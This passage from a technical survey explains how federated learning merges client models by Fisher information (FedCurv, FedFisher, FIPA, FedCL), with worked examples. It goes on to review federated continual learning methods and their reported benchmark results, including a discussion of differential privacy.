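Suppose that every weight setting is equally probable before training. The posterior for all the data is then proportional to the product of the clients' separate posteriors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With the Laplace approximation and one Fisher value per weight, the most probable shared model minimises

$$\sum_k \sum_i F_{k,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^k)^2$$

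where $\theta^k$ are the weights that client $k$ returns. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta_i = \frac{\sum_k F_{k,i}\,\theta_i^k}{\sum_k F_{k,i}} = \frac{v_i}{u_i}$$

These are the sums $u$ and $v$ that FedCurv's server already computes. If clients hold different amounts of data, each Fisher value must also be multiplied by its client's number of examples.

When all clients have the same Fisher value for a weight, that value cancels and the merged weight is the plain average. FedAvg is therefore the special case in which every client's data determines each weight equally well. In the two-client example, with curvatures 4 and 1 and preferred values 0 and 10, the merged weight is $(4 \times 0 + 1 \times 10)/(4 + 1) = 2$, the joint optimum. If both clients train to completion again, they return the same values, 0 and 10, so the merged weight stays at 2.

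Multiplying all the Fisher values by the same number doesn't change the merged model, so this merge has no penalty strength to tune. Differences in scale between clients do affect it. Under the empirical Fisher, a client that trained the earlier one-weight classifier to a probability of 0.99 would have a hundredth of the influence of a client that stopped at 0.9, although its data might be just as informative. With the exact Fisher, it would have about a ninth of the influence.

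### Short local training

The formula assumes that each client has reached the minimum of its own loss. The table shows where the two-client example settles if clients train with a learning rate of 0.1 and stop earlier.

| Local steps per round | Plain average | Fisher-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.68 | 1.80 |
| Until converged | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Plain averaging is exact when clients take a single step, and Fisher weighting is exact when they train to completion. After one step, a client with a steep loss has moved further because of that steepness, and Fisher weighting counts it again. After five steps the two methods are about equally wrong, with summed losses of 42.9 and 42.5, compared with 40 at the optimum. Subtracting each client's remaining gradient from its contribution to $v$, the correction suggested earlier for FedCurv, would also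 fix this example.

FedCurv's penalty causes a similar problem. With it, the two clients' weights end up at about 0.48 and 2.38. Averaging them in proportion to their Fisher values gives 0.86, which is further from the optimum than the plain average of 1.43. The clients' weights already reflect the penalty, so the values used to merge them should also include the penalty's curvature.

### Online Laplace approximation

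Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Federated Learning Framework with Online Laplace Approximation*, include that stiffness. Their method merges by Fisher value at the server and also penalises clients during training. Round $r$ has these steps:

1. The server sends the merged weights $\mu$ and one combined importance value $S_i$ per weight.
2. Each client minimises its own loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2$.
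3. During training, the client accumulates the squares of its gradients into an estimate $F_k$, without a separate pass over the data.
4. The client sends its weights and the updated importance values $\frac{1}{r}F_k + \frac{r-1}{r}S$.
5. The server merges the weights with the formula above and averages the importance values.

Each client sends and receives two model-sized vectors per round, twice FedAvg's traffic but less than FedCurv's.

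The factor $1/r$ prevents the importance values from growing without limit, but over many rounds it also makes them nearly the same for every client, which brings the merge close to plain averaging. By round 100, 99% of each client's value comes from the shared total. In the two-client example with $\lambda = 1$, the merged weight is 2 for two rounds and then drifts to about 3.2, where the summed loss is 43.4, still far below FedAvg's 62.5.

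Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all of which trained in every round. The labels followed a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.01, an extreme skew. They tuned the learning rate and number of local epochs for each method and tried FedCurv penalties from 1 to 10,000.

| Method | Accuracy after 100 rounds (%) | Rounds to 30% | Rounds to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
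| FedAvg | 42.16 | 23 | 73 |
| FedCurv | 41.31 | 21 | 74 |
| Online Laplace | 48.57 | 4 | 21 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two baselines, which would reduce the lead over FedAvg from 6.4 points to 5.2. With mild label skew, all the methods performed about equally well. The advantage therefore seems real but limited to clients with very different labels.

Another experiment compared ways of computing the Fisher values, using a one-layer network on MNIST and two clients that each held five of the ten digits. When clients computed a diagonal Fisher after training, as FedCurv does, the merged model was still below 83% accuracy after ten rounds, worse than FedAvg. Accumulating the squared gradients during training gave better and steadier results, because gradients are tiny near a minimum and values measured there are a poor guide to which client should have more influence.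 Keeping the full curvature matrix worked best, with nearly 90% accuracy after three rounds, but this is practical only for very small networks.

Liu and colleagues argue that squaring gradients protects privacy because an attacker cannot recover a gradient from its square. This argument is weak, since squaring removes only the sign. Averaging over many training steps probably hides more.

### Merging after a single round

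One-shot federated learning allows only one exchange between clients and server, which suits institutions that cannot stay connected. It also suits the Fisher-weighted merge, because clients can train for a long time and no penalty from earlier rounds affects their weights. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues designed FedFisher for this case. Each client trains from a common starting model, computes its Fisher values in one extra pass, and uploads them with its trained weights. The extra pass added at most 14.4% to the clients' computing time.

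FedFisher has a diagonal version and one that uses K-FAC, the Kronecker-factored form that Ritter and colleagues used for sequences of tasks. The diagonal version doubles the upload, and the K-FAC factors usually add less than ten times the size of the model. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues compressed the messages so that both versions sent no more than FedAvg. The diagonal version works with secure aggregation because the server needs only sums, but the K-FAC version is only partly compatible. Since a sum of Kronecker products is not a Kronecker product, the server must keep each client's factors.

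The tests used five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round. The networks trained from scratch were small convolutional networks, and the pre-trained network was a ResNet-18 first trained on another image collection.

| Dataset | Start | FedAvg | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scratch | 36.43 | 40.04 | 47.01 |
| CINIC-10 | Scratch | 32.43 | 37.68 | 39.16 |
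| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained | 56.89 | 79.06 | 80.42 |
| CINIC-10 | Pre-trained | 50.05 | 69.33 | 68.04 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Pre-trained | 40.63 | 62.80 | 69.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pre-trained | 30.54 | 49.00 | 48.73 |

Both versions beat FedAvg on every dataset, by 4 to 11 points from scratch and by 18 to 29 points with a pre-trained network. These gains are much larger than any that FedCurv has shown over FedAvg in tests of final accuracy. One-round averaging is a weak baseline, and FedAvg would do better with more rounds, but FedFisher kept its lead when Jhunjhunwala and colleagues allowed five rounds.

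A related method, FedLPA, also merges client models after one round. Each client computes an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer as part of a Laplace approximation, and the server combines the resulting posteriors. *FedQCal* (Koshibuchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) groups FedLPA with FedFisher among the methods whose clients send statistics derived from their data.

### Client models that are too far apart

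If two clients' weights end up far apart, the merged model lies where neither client's quadratic approximation is reliable. *Robust One Round Federated Learning with Predictive Space Bayesian Inference* (2022) objects more generally that the posterior over a network's weights typically has several peaks and looks nothing like a Gaussian. The paper instead combines the clients' predictions, where it considers a Gaussian approximation more reasonable.

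Jhunjhunwala and colleagues proved how FedFisher's error depends on the distance between the client models and the merged model, for networks with one hidden layer and clients that send the full Fisher matrix. Part of the error comes from clients that have not finished training, and shrinks with more local steps. The rest comes from the Laplace approximation, and grows with more local steps because the clients move further from the merged model. In a small test with two clients, the error fell and then rose as local training got longer. Wider networks reduced the error, since each weight has to move less.

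They explain the large gains with pre-trained networks in the same way. When clients start from a good model, their weights change less during training, so they stay closer together. The merge is therefore most promising for fine-tuning, where clients normally start from the same pre-trained model.

### Weights that no client's data determines

The denominator $u_i$ can be close to zero. Suppose two clients have Fisher values of 0.00000001 and 0.00000003 for the same weight. The merged weight then lies three-quarters of the way from the first client's value to the second's, although the difference between the Fisher values may be only estimation noise. If both Fisher values are exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. This is common in large networks.

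FedFisher fills the gap by choosing, among all the solutions, the one closest to the clients' models. For a weight with no Fisher information, this is the plain average. The server finds it by starting from the plain average and running gradient descent on the sum of the clients' quadratics:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_S \sum_k F_k\,(\theta - \theta^k)$$

Here $F_k$ is client $k$'s Fisher matrix, or its approximation, and $\eta_S$ is the server's step size. A weight with zero Fisher information stays at the average, and one with very little moves away slowly, so stopping after a limited number of steps also protects against noise in tiny Fisher values. The plain average seems a sensible default, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise tests showed that weights with zero Fisher information can still affect a network's output.

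### Hidden units in a different order

The order of hidden units does not affect a network's output, so two clients could learn the same features in a different order. Suppose one client's two hidden units have incoming weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the other client's have $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Plain averaging gives both units $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the merged network loses the distinction between them. Fisher weighting does not fix this, because it still combines weights by their position in the network.

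Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks*, match units across the client models before merging them, using only the trained models. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report that such matching works well for simple networks but much less well for convolutional ones. When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a matching method reached 39.43% accuracy, close to diagonal FedFisher but well below the K-FAC version.

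Starting all clients from the same weights may remove most of the problem. When they started from a pre-trained ResNet-18, another matching method scored within 0.3 points of plain averaging on all four datasets, which suggests that the units were already in the same order. Matching should matter more when institutions train their models independently and decide to combine them later.

### Interactions between weights

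With a diagonal Fisher matrix, each merged weight must lie between the clients' values for it, but the joint optimum may lie outside that range. Al-Shedivat, Gillenwater and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging*, point out that in general no weighted combination of the clients' optima equals the joint optimum, even in a model with two weights.

For example, let client 1's loss be lowest at $(0, 0)$ and client 2's at $(1, 0)$, with curvature matrices

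$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The joint optimum is $(0.5, -0.45)$, although the second weight is 0 at each client's own optimum. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the diagonal merge gives $(0.5, 0)$. The summed loss there is 0.25, about five times the 0.0475 at the joint optimum.

Chang and colleagues keep some of the interactions between parameters in their method, Fisher-informed parameterwise aggregation (FIPA). Each client finds the few directions in which its Fisher matrix, measured at the shared model it received, is largest and sends them with its weight update. The server multiplies each update by the client's approximate Fisher matrix and then by a pseudoinverse of the weighted sum of those matrices. The pseudoinverse inverts the sum in the directions the clients sent and gives zero elsewhere,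 so the shared model does not change in directions that no client's data determines.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, five of 100 clients took part in each round. Training began with 1,000 rounds of FedAvg, followed by 15 rounds of either FIPA or FedAvg. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, from those last 15 rounds.

| Network | Dirichlet parameter | FedAvg | FIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 23,000 weights | 0.01 | 51.12 | 60.66 |
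| Small convolutional, 23,000 weights | 0.6 | 67.00 | 69.29 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 43.10 | 51.03 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.6 | 85.94 | 87.09 |

Reporting the best of 15 rounds favours a method whose accuracy fluctuates, but FIPA also led when Chang and colleagues averaged over the rounds. These tests compare FIPA with plain averaging, not with a diagonal merge, so they don't show how much the interactions between weights contributed. FIPA also sends several model-sized vectors per client. For a ResNet-18 with about ten million weights, Chang and colleagues used FIPA only on the fully connected layers, which hold 4.4% of the weights, and gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05.

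### Importance values from the server's own data

A server that has some data can compute the importance of each weight itself. In FedCL, the method from *Continual Local Training for Better Initialization of Federated Models* (Yao and Sun, 2020), the server holds a random 1% of all the training examples. It uses this proxy dataset to compute importance values for the shared model, then sends them to the clients with the model. Clients train with an EWC penalty anchored at the shared model and return only their weights, which the server averages as usual.

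Yao and Sun describe the values as the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, but their formula averages the absolute value of each weight's gradient instead of its square. The result is closer to the square root of the Fisher information, which Benzing found to work about as well.

FedCL increases FedAvg's traffic by 50%, because only the downloads grow. Sending new importance values every ten rounds reduces the increase to 5%. In the rounds between, clients use an equal penalty on all weights, as in FedProx. Ten clients trained on CIFAR-10, two in each round, with these accuracies in percent:

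| Method | Dirichlet parameter 10 | Dirichlet parameter 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.93 | 79.23 |
| FedProx | 81.73 | 79.51 |
| FedCL | 84.05 | 82.59 |
| FedCL, values every ten rounds | 83.03 | 81.17 |

With the stronger skew, a Dirichlet parameter of 1, FedCL reached 79% accuracy in about half as many rounds as FedAvg. That skew is still mild compared with the 0.1 or 0.01 in the other tests. FedCL also had a proxy dataset with a fair sample of every class, which the baselines did not use. Fine-tuning the shared model on that data might have helped the baselines too, and many servers don't have a dataset like this.

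Newer methods use server data to choose one weight per client instead of one per parameter. *FedVG* (2026) gives more influence to clients whose models have small gradients on validation data, and interprets small gradients as low Fisher information and a flat, stable solution. This is compatible with the Fisher-weighted merge, which favours large Fisher values, because FedVG's gradients show how well a client's whole model suits the validation data. The merge uses Fisher values from the client's own data to find which parameters that data determines.

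Koshibuchi and colleagues merge client models without Fisher values, so clients send only their updates. The server fine-tunes the shared pre-trained model on a few labelled examples and compares each client's update with the resulting change. It then chooses the clients' coefficients to lower the merged model's loss on the same examples. On three image datasets, this method beat one-round FedAvg in most settings.

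## Federated clients whose tasks change over time

The federated methods described so far assume that each client keeps the same data from round to round. But a hospital may start to label a new disease, replace its scanners or have to delete old images. Federated continual learning means training a model across many clients whose data or tasks change over time, usually without access to the earlier data. *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with the example of hospitals that learn to recognise new diseases from CT scans and share what they have learned but not the scans.

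In their version, each client works through its own sequence of tasks. In most later experiments, all clients move to the next task together but hold different shares of its data. The shared model can then forget over time as well as across clients, because training on new data can erase what it learned from everyone's old data.

### Two jobs for the penalty

An EWC-style penalty can help preserve performance on the other clients' current data, all clients' earlier data, or both. FedCurv, as Shoham and colleagues published it, protects only performance on the other clients' current data, because its server recomputes the sums $u$ and $v$ every round. When a new task begins, the sums describe the old data for one more round and only the new data after that.

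If each client runs ordinary EWC and the weights are averaged as usual, each client protects only the weights that matter for its own old data. Suppose two clients share one weight, which is 0 at the end of the old task. Only client 1's old data depend on it, so its Fisher value is 9 for client 1 and 0 for client 2. The new task's loss has curvature 1 for both clients and is lowest when the weight is 10. The clients train to completion with $\lambda = 1$.

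| Importance value each client uses | Client 1 | Client 2 | Shared weight | Total loss, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 450 |
| Its own (9 and 0) | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 156.4 |
| Average of both (4.5) | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 81.8 |
| Sum of both (9) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85.5 |

With separate importance values, client 2 moves the weight freely because its penalty doesn't restrain it, and averaging the two models undoes half of client 1's protection. With averaged importance values, both clients reach the joint optimum. Summing the values instead makes every client apply the full penalty for all the old data, so that data is counted once per client and $\lambda$ must again shrink as the number of clients grows.

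Bakman, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2023) give a similar explanation for real networks in *Federated Orthogonal Training*. A client can look for weights with a low loss on its own share of the old and new tasks, but the average of several clients' weights may have a high loss on the old task as a whole.

### FedCurv-DR

The method in *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage*, FedCurv-DR, extends FedCurv to earlier data. Its intended users are museums and archives whose collections grow as they digitise more works. The server keeps a running total of importance values across clients and over time:

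$$\bar{F}_i \leftarrow \beta\,\bar{F}_i + \sum_k \tilde{F}_{k,i}$$

Here $\tilde{F}_{k,i}$ is client $k$'s importance value for weight $i$, computed with the logit reversal of EWC-DR. The decay factor $\beta$ is like the one in online EWC, and setting it to 0 gives FedCurv's sum of the latest values. Clients calculate and send importance values only every $I$ rounds, which reduces computation and traffic.

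The interval also affects which data the penalty protects. The experiments used five rounds per task, so with $I = 5$, clients measure importance once, at the end of each task. The penalty then protects only finished tasks, and the first task trains exactly as in FedAvg. With $I = 2$, clients measure importance after rounds 2 and 4, so the penalty also protects the other clients' current data.

The decay applies at every update, not once per task, so a suitable $\beta$ depends on the training schedule. With $\beta = 0.95$ and at most two updates per task, old importance values fade slowly. If clients updated every round and each task lasted 100 rounds, a task's importance values would fall to 0.6% of their original size by the end of the next task.

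It is unclear which weights serve as the anchor. The paper's formula uses the weights from the end of the previous task, but in its pseudocode the server sends clients only the current shared model and the importance values. If clients use that model as the anchor, the anchor moves every round. Suppose a weight's best value is 0 for the old task and 10 for the new one, and the penalty has the same curvature as the new loss. With the anchor fixed at 0, the weight settles at 5. With a moving anchor, it reaches 5, 7.5, 8.75, 9.38 and 9.69 over five rounds, so forgetting is delayed but not prevented.

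### The WikiArt test

The experiment used about 20,000 paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection. The model had to classify each painting into one of nine genres, such as landscape or portrait. It trained on Realism, Expressionism, Symbolism and Naive Art, in that order. The genres stayed the same while the styles changed, so this is domain-incremental learning. Three simulated clients held uneven shares of each style's paintings and trained EfficientNet-B0, a small pre-trained network, for two local epochs per round.

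In the table, backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier styles after the model learned later ones, so negative values mean forgetting. The client gap is the standard deviation of the three clients' accuracies. Both are in percentage points.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Client gap | Energy (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.18 | −11.30 | 7.22 | 29.6 |
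| FedCurv | 63.99 | −12.32 | 3.09 | 44.8 |
| FedCurv with logit reversal | 65.46 | −10.26 | 4.56 | 45.8 |
| FedCurv-DR, every 2 rounds | 66.92 | −6.92 | 2.89 | 38.5 |
| FedCurv-DR, every 5 rounds | 65.86 | −7.49 | 5.91 | 33.4 |

FedCurv forgot slightly more than FedAvg but more than halved the gap between clients, as expected from a penalty that protects what other clients have learned but not what was learned earlier. Both versions of FedCurv-DR are also consistent with this explanation. They forgot much less than FedAvg, but only the version that measured importance during each style had a small gap between clients.

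Logit reversal alone raised FedCurv's accuracy by 1.5 points. Accumulating the importance values and updating them every two rounds added another 1.5 points and cut forgetting by a third.

FedCurv used 51% more energy than FedAvg because its extra pass over the data each round is large relative to two local epochs. Updating every five rounds reduced the extra energy to 13%. The experiment ran on one machine, so these figures leave out the energy real clients would use to send data.

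The results are suggestive at most, because the test was very small. The paper reports no repeated runs, and differences of one to three points could partly be chance. All the penalised methods used the same $\lambda$, but logit reversal changes the scale of the importance values, so FedCurv may have needed a different $\lambda$. The description of the FedCurv baseline also omits $v$, the sum that carries information about the other clients' weights. The paper leaves separate tests of $I$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to future work.

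### A shared Fisher map for hospitals

Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, designed a method for hospitals that cannot keep old X-rays. DP-FedEPC combines a shared EWC penalty, stored summaries of each class and noise that protects individual images. Its server keeps one importance value per weight:

$$F_i \leftarrow \alpha F_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,F_{k,i}$$

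Each hospital $k$ counts in proportion to its number of images $n_k$. Because this averages the clients' values, the strength of the penalty does not grow with the number of hospitals, as it does in FedCurv-DR. The anchor stays at the weights from the end of the previous task. In the paper's text, hospitals measure importance once per task, but in its algorithm they send new values every round. With 40 rounds per task and $\alpha = 0.9$, the second version would leave only 1.5% of the old importance after one new task.

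The stored summaries are called prototypes. For each class, a hospital stores up to 20 of them, each a representative feature vector (the input to the network's last layer) with the scores it received. Later training penalises the last layer for giving those features different scores. The prototypes don't directly constrain the earlier layers, so only the EWC penalty discourages changes to the features themselves. This suggests that the two parts should help each other.

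Sinhal and colleagues divided CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from one hospital, among four simulated sites. Each site first labelled six findings, then added two more, then another two. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 50% is chance. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the best earlier score.

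| Method | EWC | Prototypes | Noise level | AUROC (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | No | No | 0 | 80.4 | 9.7 |
| EWC only | Yes | No | 0 | 85.0 | 3.8 |
| Prototypes only | No | Yes | 0 | 84.3 | 4.1 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 0 | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| Both, moderate noise | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| Both, strong noise | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 84.6 | 3.0 |

EWC alone added 4.6 points, and prototypes alone added 3.9. Together they added 5.8, so much of their benefit overlaps, but adding prototypes to EWC still gained 1.2 points, and adding EWC to prototypes gained 1.9. Federated training on all the tasks' data at once reached 86.8.

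This is the clearest evidence that a shared Fisher map can reduce forgetting over time in federated training, but the test was mild. Each task extended the list of findings, so later images probably still carried the earlier labels. All four sites used images from one hospital, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. Sinhal and colleagues chose the penalty strengths on validation data, and their algorithm checks the validation sets of all earlier tasks, although the method is meant to work without earlier data.

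### Differential privacy for Fisher values

Differential privacy limits how much a client's Fisher values can reveal about its data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Anyone who sees the output can learn little about whether a particular example was in the data, whatever else they know. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection.

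DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with this guarantee, modifies each training step. The client computes a separate gradient for every image and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Without the limit, one unusual image could have an unbounded influence, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Sinhal and colleagues used $C = 1$ and noise levels $\sigma$ of 0.5 and 1.

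The same limit bounds an image's effect on the Fisher values. If an image's gradient $g$ has length at most $C$, its squared entries satisfy

$$\sum_i g_i^2 \le C^2, \qquad \sqrt{\sum_i \left(g_i^2\right)^2} \le \sum_i g_i^2 \le C^2$$

One image therefore contributes a vector of length at most $C^2/N$ to an average over $N$ images. Adding noise proportional to $C^2/N$ to every Fisher value is enough to hide that contribution.

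That noise can be far larger than the Fisher values. The values sum to at most $C^2$, so in a network with 25 million weights, about the size of the ResNet-50 that Sinhal and colleagues used, the average value is at most $0.00000004$ when $C = 1$. With 20,000 images and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on each value has a standard deviation of $0.000025$, more than 600 times as large. Only weights with an importance hundreds of times the average would stand out. The noise also makes some values negative, and a program would have to set these to zero, since a negative value would lower the loss as the weight moved away from its anchor.

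Sinhal and colleagues write that hospitals clip and add noise to the Fisher values, but don't give the clipping limit or the amount of noise. Moderate noise lowered their full method's score by only 0.3 points. Either the Fisher values received less noise than this calculation assumes, or the prototypes made up for poor importance estimates. A run with EWC and noise but no prototypes would help distinguish these explanations.

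The strength of the guarantee is also uncertain. They report an $\varepsilon$ in the single digits with $\delta = 0.00001$, but that range is wide. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with an image as without it, while at $\varepsilon = 9$ the factor is about 8,100. Every release of Fisher values or prototype averages uses the images again and should count towards the total $\varepsilon$, but they do not say whether their figure includes these releases. The guarantee also covers each X-ray individually, not all of a patient's X-rays together, and CheXpert has more than three per patient on average.

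### When the tester identifies the task

Most papers on federated continual learning include a simpler baseline, in which each client runs EWC with its own Fisher values and the server averages the weights. The table shows this baseline's accuracy (%) in task-incremental tests. In the replay column, each client stores and replays only its own old examples.

| Test | No remedy | EWC on each client | Replay | Paper's own method |
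|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon: 50 tasks from eight datasets | 68.03 | 68.27 | – | 84.11 |
| Yoon: CIFAR-100, overlapping tasks | 38.96 | 41.53 | – | 55.16 |
| Bakman: CIFAR-100, IID | 63.12 | 63.13 | 65.42 | 71.90 |
| Bakman: CIFAR-100, label skew | 62.56 | 62.57 | 58.57 | 66.31 |
| Bakman: Mini-ImageNet, label skew | 41.00 | 41.09 | 49.23 | 62.06 |
| Shah: CIFAR-100, mild skew | 29.10 | 37.54 | 37.74 | 54.52 |

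Yoon and colleagues used FedProx rather than FedAvg as the plain federated baseline. Their clients learned unrelated tasks at the same time, and federation itself lowered accuracy. On the 50 tasks, clients that ran EWC without communicating reached 74.24%, about six points more than when they shared a model. FedCurv reached 72.39%, better than FedProx with EWC but still below training alone. With 100 clients and overlapping CIFAR-100 tasks, FedCurv scored 29.11% and FedProx 24.11%, one of FedCurv's clearer gains across comparisons. Clients here differ so much that protecting their weights from one another seems worthwhile.

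FedWeIT splits each client's weights into a shared part and a small part for each task. Each client chooses which of the other clients' task-specific parts to use. This avoids forcing unrelated tasks into the same weights.

In Bakman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, EWC matched plain averaging to within 0.01 points. A penalty that helped or hurt would probably have made a larger difference, so this one may have been too weak to matter. Van de Ven and Tolias gave the same explanation for earlier poor results for EWC on a single network.

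The figures in the last row come from Shah, Somireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem*. They describe EWC as on par with FedAvg, but in their table it is 8.4 points better on CIFAR-100 and 11.3 points better on Tiny-ImageNet. The penalty is unlikely to explain this gain. Adding the reported forgetting back to the final accuracy implies that FedAvg reached about 39% on each CIFAR-100 task when the task was new, and EWC about 57%. A penalty for moving away from old weights should not help a network learn new tasks that much better, so the two baselines probably differed in some other way.

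Shah and colleagues' method, FedQCL, replays stored examples from old tasks and sets the penalty strength automatically. For each old task, a client keeps a running total of how far the loss on that task's stored examples has risen above an allowed amount. A larger total gives those examples more weight in training.

### Updates that leave old outputs unchanged

Federated Orthogonal Training (FOT), by Bakman and colleagues, protects directions in each layer's input space instead of individual weights. A layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so if training on a new task changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the outputs on old inputs stay the same when $\Delta W X_{\text{old}} = 0$. The server removes from each averaged update the part that would change the outputs for the main directions of the old inputs.

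For example, if all old inputs to a unit are multiples of $(1, 1)$, the server turns an update of $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, which leaves the old outputs unchanged. A diagonal EWC penalty would discourage this harmless update.

The server finds the main directions of all the clients' inputs combined without seeing the inputs. At the end of each task, every client multiplies its inputs by random numbers and sends the server the resulting small matrix. The server computes the directions from the sum of these matrices. This works however the data are divided among clients, and it is compatible with secure aggregation. The matrices for a small ResNet-18 took 0.64 megabytes, a quarter of the model's size, and clients store nothing between tasks.

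FOT's forgetting was less than two points in every test, while EWC's was between 9 and 37. When Bakman and colleagues added noise to the matrices for a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell from 69.07% to 66.77% with IID data and from 62.06% to 60.81% with skewed data. The matrices are small, which makes them easier to protect than one Fisher value per weight.

FOT has its own capacity limit. By the end of training with IID data, the protected directions took up between 48% and 90% of the layers' input space, depending on the dataset, and a longer sequence would leave less room for new tasks. Shah and colleagues also found that FOT hardly forgot on CIFAR-100 but reached only 41.24% accuracy, compared with 51.04% for their best replay baseline, which stores the model's old outputs along with the old images.

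### When classes accumulate

EWC does worse in class-incremental learning. In *TARGET*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes. After the last task, a model trained with plain averaging on IID data scored 82.6% on the newest classes and almost zero on the rest, an average of 16.5%. In their main comparison, EWC scored 16.51% and plain averaging 16.12%.

Three papers tested a harder version with ten tasks and moderate label skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 1). *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Kang, Tu and Lee, 2026) trained from scratch. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) started every method from a pre-trained network. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

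| Method | Zhang | Kang | Dopico-Castro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.45 | 8.24 | – |
| EWC on each client | 8.84 | 8.27 | 24.96 |
| Learning without Forgetting on each client | 21.16 | 23.60 | 37.89 |
| TARGET (generated images) | 22.85 | 24.90 | 5.20 |
| FedCBDR (stored images) | – | 41.83 | – |
| ReSCENE (condensed images on the server) | – | 50.70 | – |
| FedIAL (frozen features) | – | – | 57.53 |

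EWC was no better than plain averaging in the two papers that report both. Its higher score in the third probably reflects the pre-trained network, but that paper doesn't report plain averaging, so the penalty's effect is unknown. TARGET's score also varies widely, from 5% to 25%, so small differences between methods in a single paper are weak evidence. In *Fisher-Routed Mixture of Experts for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), EWC scored 9.14% on CIFAR-100 under the hardest label skew, ahead of the federated methods FedMut (5.43%) and FedCross (6.79%), but it scored below both on CIFAR-10.

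The penalties that clients compute from different data, which Dopico-Castro and colleagues blame for EWC's failure, can only be part of the cause. In their tests, EWC was already failing when the clients had IID data, where it reached 25.41%, compared with 21.06% under the strongest skew. The larger problem is that no training step compares new classes with old ones, which also causes EWC to fail on a single network. A shared Fisher map, as in DP-FedEPC, would address the differences between clients but not this problem.

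Replay supplies those comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues found that it worked much better with examples pooled from all clients than with examples each client had kept for itself. In *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (2025), local replay raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 25.14% to 27.07%. Pooling real examples would break the rule that data stay with the client, so TARGET trains a generator on the server to produce images that the old shared model recognises. Zhang and colleagues needed about 2,000 generated images to match 1,000 stored real ones.

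ReSCENE, by Kang and colleagues, moves replay to the server. Each client condenses its data into a few artificial images per class and uploads those instead of a model. The server keeps the images and trains on all classes together. On CIFAR-100, ReSCENE took 17% less client computation than FedAvg, while EWC took 5% more and FedCBDR took 28 times as much. But the artificial images start from real ones, and the standard version gives no formal privacy guarantee. ReSCENE also needs a server with plenty of computing power.

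FedIAL, by Dopico-Castro and colleagues, is closer to FedCurv. It freezes a pre-trained network and trains only the last layer. Clients send sums computed from their features and labels, and the server combines them into the classifier that training on the pooled data would give. These sums serve the same purpose as FedCurv's $u$ and $v$. Because the features never change and the loss is quadratic, the expansion that is only approximate in EWC is exact here, and it includes the interactions between weights.

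Exact sums alone did not prevent forgetting. Clients also store up to 500 old feature vectors each, and the server sets how many they replay from each class so that classes are balanced across the federation. When each client balanced its replay on its own, forgetting on CIFAR-100 rose from about 14 points to 72, as high as EWC's.
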